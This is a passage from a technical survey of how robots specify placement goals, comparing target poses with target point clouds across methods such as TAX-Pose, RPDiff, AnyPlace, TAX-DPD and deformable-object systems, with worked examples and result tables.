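The determinant is 1 or −1. When it is −1, it prevents the result from being a mirror image, which a rigid mug can't become.

In the flat example, four equally weighted points on the mug, at (13, 0), (11, 0), (12, 1) and (12, −1), could have predicted destinations (0, 3), (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, 2). The points average to (12, 0) and the destinations to (0, 2). H has the rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0), and its decomposition gives the quarter turn, the rotation with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This rotation takes (12, 0) to (0, 12), so the shift is (0, 2) − (0, 12) = (0, −10). The rotation and shift together move the mug from (12, 0) to (0, 2), as the formula B A⁻¹ did.

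TAX-Pose also predicts where each rack point should be relative to the mug, and includes these pairs in the same fit. The fit averages out small errors in the individual destinations, but it can't correct an error that all the points share, such as a match with the wrong part of the rack.

### What happens when the objects move

If the rack moves by B and the mug by A, the predicted cross-pose should change from C to B C A⁻¹. This is the equivariance condition for a pair of objects. TAX-Pose is guaranteed to meet it when A and B are translations, because it subtracts each cloud's average position before the network computes features. A translation therefore changes neither the weights nor the residuals.

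If the rack shifts by s, each soft correspondence also shifts by s, because it is an average of rack points with weights that add up to 1. Every destination therefore shifts by s too. The differences ṽᵢ − v̄ stay the same, so H and R don't change, and t becomes t + s. The mug's final position shifts by s, which keeps it on its peg. If the mug shifts by u instead, t becomes t − Ru and the mug ends up in the same place as before.

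Rotations are harder because the network has to turn the residual. In the flat example, before the rack turned, its two points were at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the mug point belonged at (3, 0). The same weights gave (0.5, 0), so the residual had to be (2.5, 0). When the rack turns, the soft correspondence turns with it, but the network has to output a new residual. If it outputs the old one, the predicted destination is (2.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 3). TAX-Pose has to learn from randomly rotated training examples how to turn the residual, with no guarantee that it will do so correctly for every rotation.

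Eisner and colleagues obtain the guarantee by predicting distances instead of destinations. For each mug point, their network estimates how far it should be from several rack points when the task is complete. In the flat example, the mug's centre should be 1 unit from one rack point and 3 units from the other. These distances are the same before and after the turn because the network estimates them from features that do not change when either object moves.

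The program then uses multilateration to find the location that best fits the distances, and finishes with the same SVD fit. Eisner and colleagues require distances to at least three rack points, but three distances leave two possible locations, one on each side of the plane through the points. A distance to a fourth point outside that plane is needed to tell which is right. In simulated placement tasks, their method was more precise than earlier ones trained on the same amount of data.

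### How well TAX-Pose worked

Pan and colleagues tested their system in simulation and on a real robot, with tasks such as putting a pan into an oven and hanging a mug on a rack. They claim state-of-the-art results in both settings and say the system also worked on unseen objects, in some cases after training on only ten real demonstrations.

Eisner and colleagues also rank TAX-Pose above NDF, although NDF, unlike TAX-Pose, guarantees equivariance to rotations. The ranking is not independent, since Eisner and his co-author David Held also worked on TAX-Pose. If the ranking is right, guaranteed equivariance is not enough to make a method accurate.

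All three systems need each point labeled in advance as part of the mug or the rack. Software can usually separate the objects in an image, but Simeonov and colleagues note that it regularly performs poorly on objects in unusual orientations, which are the cases equivariance is supposed to cover.

They also need objects from a known category. A system that has learned about mugs can't be expected to find the right part of a colander. The descriptor methods can have trouble even with an unusual mug, since *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging* (2023) reports that R-NDF's matching tends to fail when its network represents a shape badly. *Local Neural Descriptor Fields* (2023) tries to transfer demonstrations to unseen categories by describing the geometry near each point instead of the whole object.

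Finally, each system returns only one placement, even when several would be correct, as when a rack has four free pegs. Later methods, such as the one by He and colleagues and the version of TAX-Pose in *Planning from Point Clouds over Continuous Actions for Multi-object Rearrangement* (2025), can propose several.

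## What happens when many placements would do?

A rack with several free pegs also causes trouble during training. Suppose it has two, one 12 cm above the other, and a person uses the upper peg in half the demonstrations and the lower peg in the other half. The network receives much the same point clouds in both halves, so if it gives one answer per scene, it has to give the same answer for both. Training typically minimises the average squared error. If the answer is x cm above the lower peg, this average is

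½x² + ½(12 − x)²,

which comes to 72 cm² at either peg but only 36 cm² halfway between them. The network therefore learns to release the mug 6 cm from both pegs, and the mug falls.

A placement task with several separate correct answers is multimodal, and each answer is a mode. Averaging the answers causes the same problem for rotations as for positions. If the two pegs stick out from opposite sides of the post, the two hanging orientations can differ by half a turn, and the average is a quarter turn away from both. TAX-Pose's soft correspondences average in a similar way. If a point on the handle matches both pegs equally well, each peg gets a weight of ½, and the point's soft correspondence is in mid-air between them.

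In *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging* (2023), a network that gives one answer per scene succeeded less often as the number of possible placements grew. The network, a simplified version of Neural Shape Mating, predicts the object's motion in a single step. It hung a mug in 83% of simulated trials on a rack with one hook, 17% on a rack with two hooks and 1% when there were several racks. The racks in the harder tests also varied more in shape, so the number of hooks may not explain the whole drop. A second version takes a random input, which lets it give different answers for the same scene. It succeeded in 39% of the two-hook trials, but its answers changed too smoothly between distinct placements. On a partly filled bookshelf, some of them put the book between two free slots.

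### Undoing a displacement in stages

In the same paper, Simeonov and colleagues address this problem with Relational Pose Diffusion (RPDiff), a diffusion model. This type of network starts from a random guess and removes the randomness over many steps. RPDiff applies this process, which image generators often use, to the pose of an object.

The training examples are finished placements, such as the point clouds of a mug on a peg and of the scene around it. As in TAX-Pose, a program displaces the mug by a random rigid motion, and the network learns to move it back. But RPDiff uses displacements of five sizes, numbered t = 1 to 5, and the network predicts only one of t equal steps back. If the program has moved the mug 15 cm and turned it 60° at t = 3, the correct output is a 5 cm shift and a 20° turn back towards its pose on the peg.

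Small displacements make it clear which peg the mug came from. Suppose the two pegs are 12 cm apart, the displacements along the line between them follow a normal distribution, and the network is given a mug 1 cm above the lower peg. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, the mug is about 3 million times more likely to have come from the lower peg than from the upper one, so the best prediction is the lower peg. If the standard deviation is 12 cm, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 4.8 cm above the lower peg. So the network still averages the two positions in the early stages, when displacements are large, but it moves the mug only part of the way, and the later stages determine which peg the mug goes to.

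To place a new mug, the program makes K copies of its point cloud and puts them at random positions within the box that encloses the scene, in widely varying orientations. It then applies the network to each copy repeatedly, adding a small random motion after each prediction. This motion shrinks to nothing by the end and helps the copies settle at different pegs.

At every step, the network receives only the scene points inside a box around the mug's current position, which shrinks as the mug approaches its final pose. A peg looks much the same whatever else is on the table, so a close view should help the network handle unfamiliar scenes. RPDiff hung 58% of mugs with the whole scene as input, 76% with a fixed-size box and 86% with a shrinking box. For cans, the success rates were 42%, 75% and 85%.

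The result is K candidate poses, some of which may be wrong. A separate classifier network scores each candidate between 0 and 1, and the robot uses the highest-scoring one unless it has other constraints to meet. The classifier learns from finished demonstrations, which count as successes, and from displaced copies of them, which count as failures.

### Five simulated tasks

Each RPDiff model learned one task from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 scripted demonstrations in simulation. The table shows success rates over 100 trials. R-NDF is the relational descriptor method from the previous section, without its final refinement network. The coarse-to-fine method divides the scene into small cubes, scores each as a location for the object's centre, repeats this at higher resolution around the best one, then picks a rotation from a fixed list.

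| Task | RPDiff | R-NDF | Coarse-to-fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, one rack with one hook | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Mug, one rack with two hooks | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Mug, several racks | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Book, partly filled shelf | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Can, on other cans or in free shelf space | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

R-NDF did reasonably well with one hook but failed completely with several racks. *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging* attributes this to R-NDF compressing the whole scene into one description, which can't represent every possible arrangement of racks. The coarse-to-fine method can represent several answers, but its rotations were often slightly off, enough to make an insertion fail.

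The simulator had no robot. A controller used prior knowledge of the task to compute a nearby starting pose and pushed the object directly from there, so the success rates leave out any difficulty in grasping the object or reaching the peg. Later, He and colleagues tested their point-by-point method on the same tasks. On a real arm, RPDiff's ability to propose several placements was useful because the robot could not reach some of the correct ones or would have hit something on the way.

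### Coverage and precision

A success rate measures only the one placement that the program carries out. Two further measures describe the whole set of candidates:

coverage = correct placements with a candidate nearby / all correct placements,

precision = candidates near a correct placement / all candidates.

RPDiff defines "near" as within 3.5 cm and 5°. Suppose a rack has four free pegs and a model returns eight poses, six at the first peg, one at the second and one in mid-air. Its coverage is 2/4 and its precision is 7/8. Both numbers are needed, because a model that always returns a pose at the first peg has perfect precision but a coverage of only 1/4. Scattering thousands of poses over the table may cover all four pegs, but with very low precision.

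Generating more candidates generally covers more of the correct placements. With 32 candidates, RPDiff covered over half of the correct placements on average, and the coarse-to-fine method covered slightly fewer. RPDiff's precision stayed high even with more than 200 candidates, while the coarse-to-fine method's fell. If four pegs were equally likely, 16 correct samples would cover 99% of them on average. RPDiff's lower coverage means that either its test scenes had far more than four correct placements or its samples landed on some placements more often than others.

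### Finding the pegs first

A robot can avoid relying on chance by listing the pegs before it computes any poses. Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (2025) do this in *AnyPlace* by giving a photograph of the scene to Molmo, a vision-language model that can point at things in an image, with a prompt such as "point to the tip of sticks on which I can hang a cup". For each point Molmo returns, the program cuts out the surrounding part of the scene's point cloud. A diffusion model very similar to RPDiff's then predicts the object's pose within that region.

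The pose model receives only one peg at a time, so it does not need to select among several. It can also learn from simple synthetic data, since a hole or a peg looks similar on many objects. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 objects, including cups, racks, vials and vial holders, with 5,370 placements between them. The placements cover stacking, insertion and hanging.

They tested the system with a simulated arm that had to pick up each object and place it. When each model learned a single type of placement, the success rates were as follows.

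| Task | AnyPlace | RPDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| Inserting a peg into its only hole | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Hanging a cup | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Inserting a vial into a rack with many holes | 92.7% | 16.5% |

The two systems score similarly on the first three tasks but very differently on the last, which combines many possible placements with a tight fit. When one model had to learn all the placement types, AnyPlace's vial score dropped to 75.3% and RPDiff's rose to 24.3%. RPDiff ran without its classifier because Zhao and colleagues left classifiers out of every system to count how many samples each one needs. RPDiff would probably have done better with its classifier, though a classifier can't help if none of the candidates is correct. In the coverage test on vials, RPDiff found successful placements for fewer than 10% of the holes, while AnyPlace came close to its maximum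 coverage after one sample per hole.

On a real arm, AnyPlace inserted 8 of 10 vials and RPDiff inserted none. The test was small but fairly demanding, since both systems had learned only from synthetic objects and Zhao and colleagues had blocked some of the holes with tape or other vials.

The pose model can still predict placements that nobody wants. In a test of insertion accuracy, the objects looked nearly the same at both ends, and AnyPlace and RPDiff predicted upright and upside-down poses about equally often. The prompt can't prevent this because it affects only where Molmo points and isn't passed to the pose model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't distinguish between different types of placement at the same location. A person could use the prompt to choose the upper peg, but not to choose whether the mug hangs by its handle or sits on the peg mouth first.

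### Choosing a pose in words

Other systems derive the orientation from the instruction as well. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoFar*, link words to directions on an object. Their network receives an object's point cloud X and a phrase ℓ, and returns a unit vector

s = F(X, ℓ),

which they call a semantic orientation. For a mug and the word "handle", it should be the direction in which the handle sticks out. To hang the mug, a vision-language model could decide that the handle should point up and the mouth towards the robot. SoFar then computes the rotation that best turns the current directions into the desired ones, with the same kind of fit that TAX-Pose applies to points. Both directions are necessary. If the instruction fixes only the handle, the mug can still turn about the vertical, and the program has to pick one of infinitely many rotations.

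The network learned from more than 350,000 3D models, which GPT-4o had labelled by matching each phrase to one of six standard views. On 128 test objects, the largest version came within 5° of the correct direction in 66% of cases but was off by more than 45° in 19%.

Qi and colleagues also released Open6DOR V2, the benchmark on which Baik and colleagues later tested their closed-loop system. Some of its roughly 4,400 tasks specify only a position, some only a rotation and some both. A position can be defined relative to one object, such as left of it, or to several, such as between two of them. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the predicted pose was within the tolerance.

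| System | Tested by | Position | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open6DOR-GPT | Qi and colleagues | 74.9 | 41.1 | 35.6 |
| SoFar | Qi and colleagues | 93.0 | 57.0 | 48.7 |
| SoFar | Baik and colleagues | 93.7 | 31.3 | 26.3 |
| Closed-loop agent | Baik and colleagues | 94.4 | 56.6 | 46.4 |

SoFar's position score is nearly the same in both tests, but its rotation score is 26 points lower in the second. The drop is surprising because the second test used GPT-5.2 as SoFar's vision-language model, which is newer than any model available for the first. If the second test is more representative, the closed-loop agent scores 20 points higher than SoFar at getting both position and rotation right. If the first is, the agent scores slightly lower. The agent is also slow, with calls to GPT-5.2 taking about four minutes per scene on position tasks.

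In every row, the rotation score is more than 33 points below the position score. Baik and colleagues note that most of the benchmark's rotation tasks involve simple orientations, such as upright or lying down, so unusual angles don't explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that current models have trouble connecting a rotation to what they see. When Baik and colleagues described the coordinate axes only in words instead of also drawing them as arrows on the images, success on a sample of tasks that required both position and rotation fell from 40.6% to 31.1%. Execution errors reduce success further, and with a simulated arm the agent completed only 14.1% of these tasks.

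### Accepting any correct placement

Most instructions describe a region, so a benchmark that measures the distance to one recorded answer would reject many good placements. *PlaceIt3D* (Abdelreheem, Aleotti and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether a placement meets the instruction's conditions. The robot must put a new object into a 3D scan of a real room, for example between a chair and a table and facing the television. In that example, a program accepts any placement where the object collides with nothing, is between the chair and the table, and has a cone around its forward direction that meets the television.

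The training examples for the PlaceWizard network also contain all the correct placements. Each example marks every point in the scan where the object could stand and which of eight directions it could face there. The network learns to predict these marks, so its output approximates the goal set. But the final step returns only the highest-scoring point and the highest-scoring direction at that point.

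PlaceWizard met 54.1% of the spatial conditions but only 12.1% of the facing conditions. Versions that always left the object at 0° met between 5.7% and 7.7% of the facing conditions, so learning to predict the direction added only 4.4 to 6.4 percentage points. PlaceWizard met every condition in 29.4% of examples, which is higher than its facing score because most instructions don't mention a direction. In the published version of the paper, Abdelreheem and colleagues say that nobody checked the automatically generated data by hand.

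Martin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReRef-3D*, work with simpler scenes, in which a model moves one block, ball or cylinder on a table. For a scene S and an instruction e, they define the set of acceptable positions as

F(S, e) = {q on the table : every relation in e holds at q, and the object fits there}.

For a single object whose orientation doesn't matter, the goal set S* is a region of acceptable positions. Suppose a robot is told to put a small block to the left of a large cylinder in the middle of an otherwise empty table 6 units wide. "Left" covers everything within 45° of the leftward direction, and the two centres must be at least 1.35 units apart. If the leftward direction is parallel to the table's edge, the acceptable region covers about 21% of the table. Two correct placements can be more than half the table's width apart.

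Martin and colleagues checked whether these rules match ordinary usage by asking three people to choose positions for 100 instructions. Their choices satisfied the rules in 97, 97 and 93 cases.

On the benchmark, PlaceWizard's accuracy was 19.7% when trained on one recorded position and 79.7% when trained on the whole region. The second version also had a different training loss, a different way of querying the network and a point encoder that could adapt during training, so the target does not explain the whole difference. LLaVA-3D, a general vision-language model for 3D scenes, however, reached 69.0% when trained on single points. Its answers satisfied the stated relation 95.3% of the time, but more than a quarter were off the table or collided with something. A single example point shows which side of the cylinder is meant but not where the acceptable region ends.

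Narrow regions remained difficult even with region training. PlaceWizard placed every object correctly when the instruction gave a simple direction, but only 41.1% when the object had to be the nearest one to its anchor and 25.8% when it had to be directly in line with the anchor.

Neither benchmark could include the mug rack. PlaceIt3D allows only horizontal surfaces and turns about the vertical axis, and ReRef-3D ignores orientation altogether.

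### Who chooses the peg?

A target pose on one peg is too strict for a person who would accept any peg. If that person prefers the top peg, the pose is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify how the other pegs compare. Replacing the pose with the full goal set S* allows every acceptable peg but still doesn't express the preference, since all members of a set count equally. The robot can hang the mug on only one peg, so something has to choose, and that choice favors one peg whether or not the person has a preference.

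These systems usually choose a placement without considering which one the person would prefer. PlaceWizard takes the point with the highest score. Baik and colleagues' agent stops at the first pose that its vision-language model judges to fit the instruction. In simulation, AnyPlace pairs candidate poses with candidate grasps and discards the combinations the robot can't carry out, so it tends to choose pegs that are easy to reach.

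RPDiff's classifier may remove a preference that the demonstrations contain. Suppose a person hangs nine mugs out of ten on the upper peg because a toddler can reach the lower one. The training data then contains nine times as many successes at the upper peg, but also about nine times as many failures around it, because the failures are displaced copies of the same demonstrations. The ratio of successes to failures is similar at both pegs, so a well-trained classifier should score them about equally. More of the candidates may still be at the upper peg, but the final choice could depend on a tiny difference in how neatly the mug hangs.

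The person could instead state the preference separately, either in the instruction or as a penalty for each peg, and the program could pick the candidate with the lowest penalty among those that pass the classifier. This works only if at least one candidate uses the preferred peg. If a tenth of samples land on that peg, a batch of ten will miss it entirely 35% of the time, and a batch of 32 will miss it 3% of the time.

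## When is a target point cloud better than a target pose?

A target pose specifies where an object's own axes should go, so somebody has to choose where on the object those axes start. The mug's axes start at the centre of its base, which is why a half-size mug in the same pose misses the peg by nearly 4 cm. If the axes started at the centre of the hole in the handle, one target pose would hang both mugs. But the robot may also have to stand the mugs on a shelf. The hole is 5 cm above the base of the full-size mug and 2.5 cm above the base of the half-size one, so a pose that stands the large mug on the shelf would leave the small one 2.5 cm above it. The best place for the axes depends on the task, and for mugs of very different shapes there may be no good place.

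A target point cloud doesn't require defining axes on the object, because each point has its own destination. It is no more transferable than a pose, since the destinations for one mug are wrong for any other. He et al., who developed a system named TAX-DPD, argue that the advantage is in learning, because a consistent pose is hard to define across a category of differently shaped objects, while a network predicting destinations can rely on local shape. For example, points on a mug's handle belong next to a peg whether the mug is large or small.

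### From a rough location to a rigid pose

Diffusion networks for point clouds usually rescale their object to a standard size. On a cluttered table, scaling to the mug may leave the pegs too far away for the network to cover them all, while scaling to the whole scene makes placement less precise. An error of 1% is 1 mm on a 10 cm mug but 1 cm in a scene a metre wide. TAX-DPD therefore picks a rough location in the scene first, then works out the exact placement around it.

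To find the rough location, a network predicts a weight wᵢ and an offset rᵢ for every scene point pᵢ. Each pᵢ + rᵢ is a proposal for where the mug's centre should go, and its weight is the probability of choosing it. The proposals form a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions with one centred on each proposal. Training minimises

L = −log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖pᵢ + rᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ²),

where μ is the mug's centre in the demonstration and σ is a fixed width. This loss doesn't reward a compromise between two pegs, as the squared error does. Suppose the pegs are 12 cm apart, each is used in half the demonstrations, and σ is 2 cm. With half the weight on each peg, the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. With all the weight halfway between them, it is 36/8 = 4.5. To place a mug, the program draws one proposal at random according to the weights.

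Let g be the proposal it draws. The mug's target cloud, measured from g, is the sum φ + ρ. Here ρ is the position of the cloud's centre, and φ is the same cloud shifted so that its centre is at zero. If g is 3 cm too low, ρ should be 3 cm upwards, while φ, which contains the mug's orientation, does not change. A second network predicts both by diffusion, in 100 steps. In training, a program mixes noise into the correct values,

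φₜ = √ᾱₜ φ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε,

and does the same to ρ, with ᾱₜ falling from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise takes over. It also adds random rotations to φ, because noise in the individual points would not teach the network to correct a mug that is turned as a whole. At each step, the program adds the current φ and ρ together and puts the resulting mug into the scene cloud. The network's next input therefore includes the remaining gap between handle and peg.

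The network moves each of the mug's 512 points independently, so the predicted cloud is not exactly rigid and can even describe a bent mug, which a pose cannot. To correct this, He and colleagues use RANSAC, a method for fitting data that contain outliers. It picks three points, computes the rigid motion that takes them to their predicted destinations, and counts how many other points the same motion brings close to theirs. After many tries, it keeps the motion that fits the most points and refits it to all of those points with the SVD method that TAX-Pose uses. Suppose 32 of the 512 destinations are 10 cm off in the same direction. Fitting all the points equally would shift the mug by about 6 mm, while RANSAC would leave those 32 out of the fit.

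### How much of the gain comes from the points?

He and colleagues tested TAX-DPD on the five simulated tasks that Simeonov and colleagues designed for RPDiff, with 100 trials per task. They also built a pose variant, which is identical to TAX-DPD except that its second network denoises a rotation and a shift instead of a point cloud. The RPDiff figures come from its original paper.

| Task | TAX-DPD | Pose variant | RPDiff |
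|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, one rack with one hook | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Mug, one rack with two hooks | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Mug, several racks | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Book, partly filled shelf | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Can, on other cans or in free shelf space | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

TAX-DPD leads RPDiff by 9 points on average, but the pose variant also leads RPDiff by 5, so more than half of the lead comes from parts of the design other than point prediction. Predicting points does not guarantee good results. When the network denoised the whole cloud at once, without separating φ from ρ, the average fell to 0.72, well below the pose variant. TAX3D, an earlier system that also predicts points, averaged 0.48 with the same rigid fit.

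Using target point clouds instead of poses probably does raise the success rate. Over all five tasks, TAX-DPD succeeded in 486 of 500 trials and the pose variant in 465. If the trials are independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons, though this doesn't account for luck in training the two networks.

Variation in mug shape is a less certain explanation for why target point clouds help. To test it, He and colleagues compared the several-racks task with a version that always uses the same mug and the same racks. With one mug shape, TAX-DPD succeeded in 98% of trials and the pose variant in 97%. With many shapes, the figures were 95% and 89%. This fits the argument about axes, but a 6-point gap in 100 trials would arise by chance about one time in nine. The racks also varied, so they may explain part of the gap. The pose variant also did worse with books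 and cans, which vary less in shape than mugs.

The comparison is about what a network should predict. In all these tests, the cloud is converted to a pose before the robot moves anything, so the controller gets a pose from both systems. An engineer with exact models of the mug and the rack would gain nothing by specifying destinations for 512 points instead of the six numbers of a pose.

He and colleagues also had a real robot arm insert three kinds of electrical connector, after 20 demonstrations for each. According to the project page, *Object-Centric Point Diffusion for 3D Goal Prediction*, the robot's grip on the plug varied randomly by up to 10° and 5 mm. The table shows the number of successful insertions out of 20 and the average errors of the predicted placements.

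| Connector | TAX-DPD | TAX-Pose |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | 20 (0.72 mm, 1.18°) | 16 (1.04 mm, 1.64°) |
| DSUB-25 | 16 (1.00 mm, 1.36°) | 16 (0.93 mm, 3.16°) |
| SSD | 17 (2.75 mm, 2.77°) | 0 (16.18 mm, 13.81°) |

TAX-DPD also succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a version of the waterproof task with several correct placements. The tolerances are tight, as TAX-Pose's placements of the waterproof connector were off by an average of 0.99 mm when they succeeded and 1.35 mm when they failed. He and colleagues attribute TAX-Pose's failure on the SSD connector to the plug's height, because a small rotation error at the bottom face becomes a large position error at the gripper. This could explain the 16 mm position error but not the 13.81° rotation error, since a rigid plug has the same rotation error at both ends.

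These trials show that a predicted cloud can yield a pose accurate to about a millimetre. They don't compare clouds with poses, because TAX-Pose also predicts destinations for points, and each connector has only one shape.

### Cloth has no pose

A rigid motion, which combines a rotation and a shift, preserves the distance between any two points on an object. The short edges of a 60 cm towel are 60 cm apart when it lies flat but may be only a few centimetres apart when it hangs over a rail. No rigid motion can take the towel from flat to hanging, so the robot needs a goal other than a target pose.

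*Non-rigid Relative Placement through 3D Dense Diffusion* (Cai, Donca and colleagues, 2024) replaces TAX-Pose's single rigid motion with a separate displacement Δxᵢ for each cloth point xᵢ. The points xᵢ + Δxᵢ should form a correct arrangement with the anchor object, such as a hanger. The simulated cloths start as grids of 25 × 25 points, so the full list of displacements, called the cross-displacement, can have up to 1,875 numbers, whereas a pose has six. As with the mug and its rack, the task stays complete if the cloth and the hanger move together. Cai and colleagues also allow a continuous set of correct final clouds, which suits cloth because it rarely hangs in exactly the same folds twice.

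Their system, TAX3D, uses diffusion to predict the displacements. *Object-Centric Goal Prediction Towards Precise, Generalizable Placement* (Cai, 2025) presents TAX-DPD, under an earlier name, as the second version of TAX3D. In the main simulated test, the robot had to hang a cloth by passing the hanger's rod through a hole in it. After 64 demonstrations, TAX3D hung 90% of unfamiliar cloths when the hanger's position was within the range used in training, and 85% when it was outside that range. A 3D diffusion policy, which predicts arm movements from point clouds without predicting a goal, hung 38% and 3%. Each figure comes from 40 trials.

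The point-by-point goal doesn't explain all of this lead. TAX3D measures the cloth and the hanger each from its own centre. A version that measured both in room coordinates succeeded in 88% of trials within the training range but in none outside it. A target point cloud in room coordinates is thus no better than a target pose in room coordinates when the hanger has moved.

On a harder version with two hangers and two holes in the cloth, TAX-DPD succeeded in 78% of trials and TAX3D in 50%. The same learned controller carried out both systems' goals. Cai and colleagues also trained TAX3D on ten videos of people hanging real cloth, and a real robot then completed the task with new hanger positions, but they give no success rate.

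In these tests, any cloth with the rod through a hole counts as a success, however the rest of it hangs. *DefFlow* (Singh, Orozco and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter task, in which a simulated robot must drape a cloth over a solid object so that the whole cloth matches a target point cloud. An episode succeeds if the cloth's points are on average less than 3 cm from their targets. The *DefFlow* system succeeded in 49.0% of episodes. The best competitor, which was given the grasp-then-move sequence in advance, succeeded in 33.3%, and an adapted 3D diffusion policy, representing clay-shaping systems such as *PinchBot* (2025), succeeded in 25%.

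The hanging and draping tests use different tasks and data, so their success rates aren't comparable. But they illustrate how much a full target cloud can require. If a person only wants a towel on a rail, specifying the exact location of each corner adds an unnecessary requirement.

A target cloud can even be impossible to reach. For example, its points could describe a towel 10% longer than the real one. Singh and colleagues avoid this by having scripted robots handle the objects in randomly varied ways and using the final shape in each episode as its goal, so a robot has already reached every goal.

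### Soft tissue, dough and sand

A surgical robot may have to pull tissue aside so that a surgeon can see or cut what lies beneath. In *DeformerNet*, Thach, Cho and colleagues (2023) describe a network that takes the tissue's current point cloud and a target point cloud and outputs the gripper's next movement. They tested it in simulation on 900 unfamiliar target shapes of boxes, cylinders and half-ellipsoids. On average, the network made about 1.6 movements before stopping. They judged that even the worst results for boxes looked decently similar to the target.

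Somebody still had to supply the target cloud, so the follow-up, *DefGoalNet* (Thach, Watts and colleagues, 2023), trained a network on demonstrations to predict it. The robot had to lift a layer of fatty tissue off a simulated kidney. The network predicted the target shape from the tissue's cloud and the visible part of the kidney, and DeformerNet moved the tissue towards that shape. The score was the percentage of tissue points that ended up beyond a plane through the middle of the kidney. After only ten demonstrations, the median was nearly 90%. A network trained on 100 simulated demonstrations also worked on a real robot, which pulled a soft object off a 3D-printed kidney in all 15 trials.

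With more demonstrations, up to 10,000, the predicted clouds came closer to the demonstrated ones and looked more realistic. The clouds learned from ten demonstrations were cruder but mostly good enough, because the task only required the tissue to be past the plane, whatever the exact shape of its folds.

When a robot shapes dough, the goal is usually just the final shape. In *RoboCraft* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a robot pinches modelling clay into letters and other shapes after learning from 10 minutes of real interaction. Its target is an unordered set of points that does not specify which bit of clay should end up where. The robot plans its pinches to minimise a mixture of the earth mover's distance and the Chamfer distance to that set. *RoboCook* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to 15 tools, including rollers, cutters and punches.

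RoboCook's letter cookies were only slightly closer to the targets than RoboCraft's. The Chamfer distance was 0.0062 against 0.0066, and the earth mover's distance was 0.0042 against 0.0044. Both differences are smaller than the spread between trials, though Shi and colleagues describe RoboCook's lead as large on every measure. Human evaluators saw a bigger difference, giving RoboCook's letters 0.90 and RoboCraft's 0.54.

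A likely reason for the disagreement is that both distances add up errors over the whole surface, while people recognise a letter by a few features. Suppose an R has no hole, and the 15 of its 300 surface points that should line the hole are each 5 mm from their targets. If the other points have no error, the average error is only 0.25 mm. So the distance to a target cloud may poorly predict whether a person will accept the result, even when the cloud describes exactly the shape that person wants.

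In another DefFlow test, the robot used a paddle to sweep a simulated pile of sand into target shapes. Grains can swap places without changing the pile's shape, so Singh and colleagues compared the piles as volumes. The overlap with the target (IoU) averaged 64%, compared with 59% for the best alternative.

### What the points leave out

DeformerNet represents both the current shape and the target as point clouds of just the visible surfaces, so two tissue shapes that differ only at the back can look like the same goal. RoboCraft and RoboCook use four cameras around the table, but the gripper and the dough itself still hide parts of the surface, so their software fills the gaps by reconstructing a closed surface. Shi and colleagues note that the method RoboCook uses when much of the dough is hidden tends to miss dents.

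Even a point cloud of the whole outer surface wouldn't show what is inside. Shi and colleagues count a dumpling as successful if its skin is thin enough and completely covers the filling. A closed dumpling with a thick skin and little filling can have the same surface as one with a thin skin and plenty of filling, so a camera would have to check the thickness before the robot closes the dumpling.

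Missing correspondence causes a different problem. Suppose a 60 × 40 cm towel lies flat on a table. A robot could fold the left half over the right, or fold the right half over the left and then give the folded towel half a turn on the table. Either way, the folded towel measures 30 × 40 cm and has its crease on the left. If both results lie in the same place, their unordered clouds match and the Chamfer distance is practically 0. But the same point on the towel ends up, on average, 20 cm away from where the other method would put it, because the half turn swaps the towel's long edges.

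For a plain towel, the Chamfer distance gives the right answer, and a goal with correspondence would reject a good fold. But if the underside of the left half has a monogram, it matters which half the robot folds over. Folding the left half over puts the monogram on top, while folding the right half over leaves it against the table.

Thach and colleagues call the distance between corresponding points "much more reliable" than the Chamfer distance, but they can compute it only in simulation, where every point has a fixed number. TAX3D and TAX-DPD likewise need known correspondences for training. For a rigid object, the robot's recorded movements provide them. For real cloth, Cai and colleagues used software to track points through a video, which is difficult when the cloth folds over itself. For this reason, He and colleagues left real cloth to future work.

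A target cloud also contains no information about the material. Thach and colleagues trained separate DeformerNet models for tissue with a stiffness of about 1, 5 and 10 kPa, so the choice of model, not the goal, accounted for stiffness. Nor does the cloud show whether an object will keep its shape when released. A short strip of tissue that a gripper is stretching can have the same cloud as a longer strip at rest. During surgery, the robot is supposed to keep holding the tissue, but cookie dough, which springs back a little, has to keep its shape after the gripper lets go.

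Thach and colleagues also assume in DefGoalNet that the final state alone defines success. They acknowledge this limitation, because how the object gets there matters in many applications, and suggest predicting a sequence of target shapes instead of one. A sequence would constrain the intermediate shapes too, but a point cloud of the tissue's upper surface would still look the same if the tissue had torn underneath.

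## How do policies and world models steer towards a geometric target?

A target pose or point cloud doesn't specify arm movements, so the robot must turn it into actions. It can give the target to a motion planner as the endpoint of a path, or to a learned policy along with the camera data. It can also use a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions and compare how close each result is to the target.

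### Planning a path to the endpoint

A motion planner is enough when the gripper holds the object firmly, because the object then goes wherever the gripper goes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NovaFlow*, compute the gripper's target pose as

T_gripper = T_object · T_grasp,

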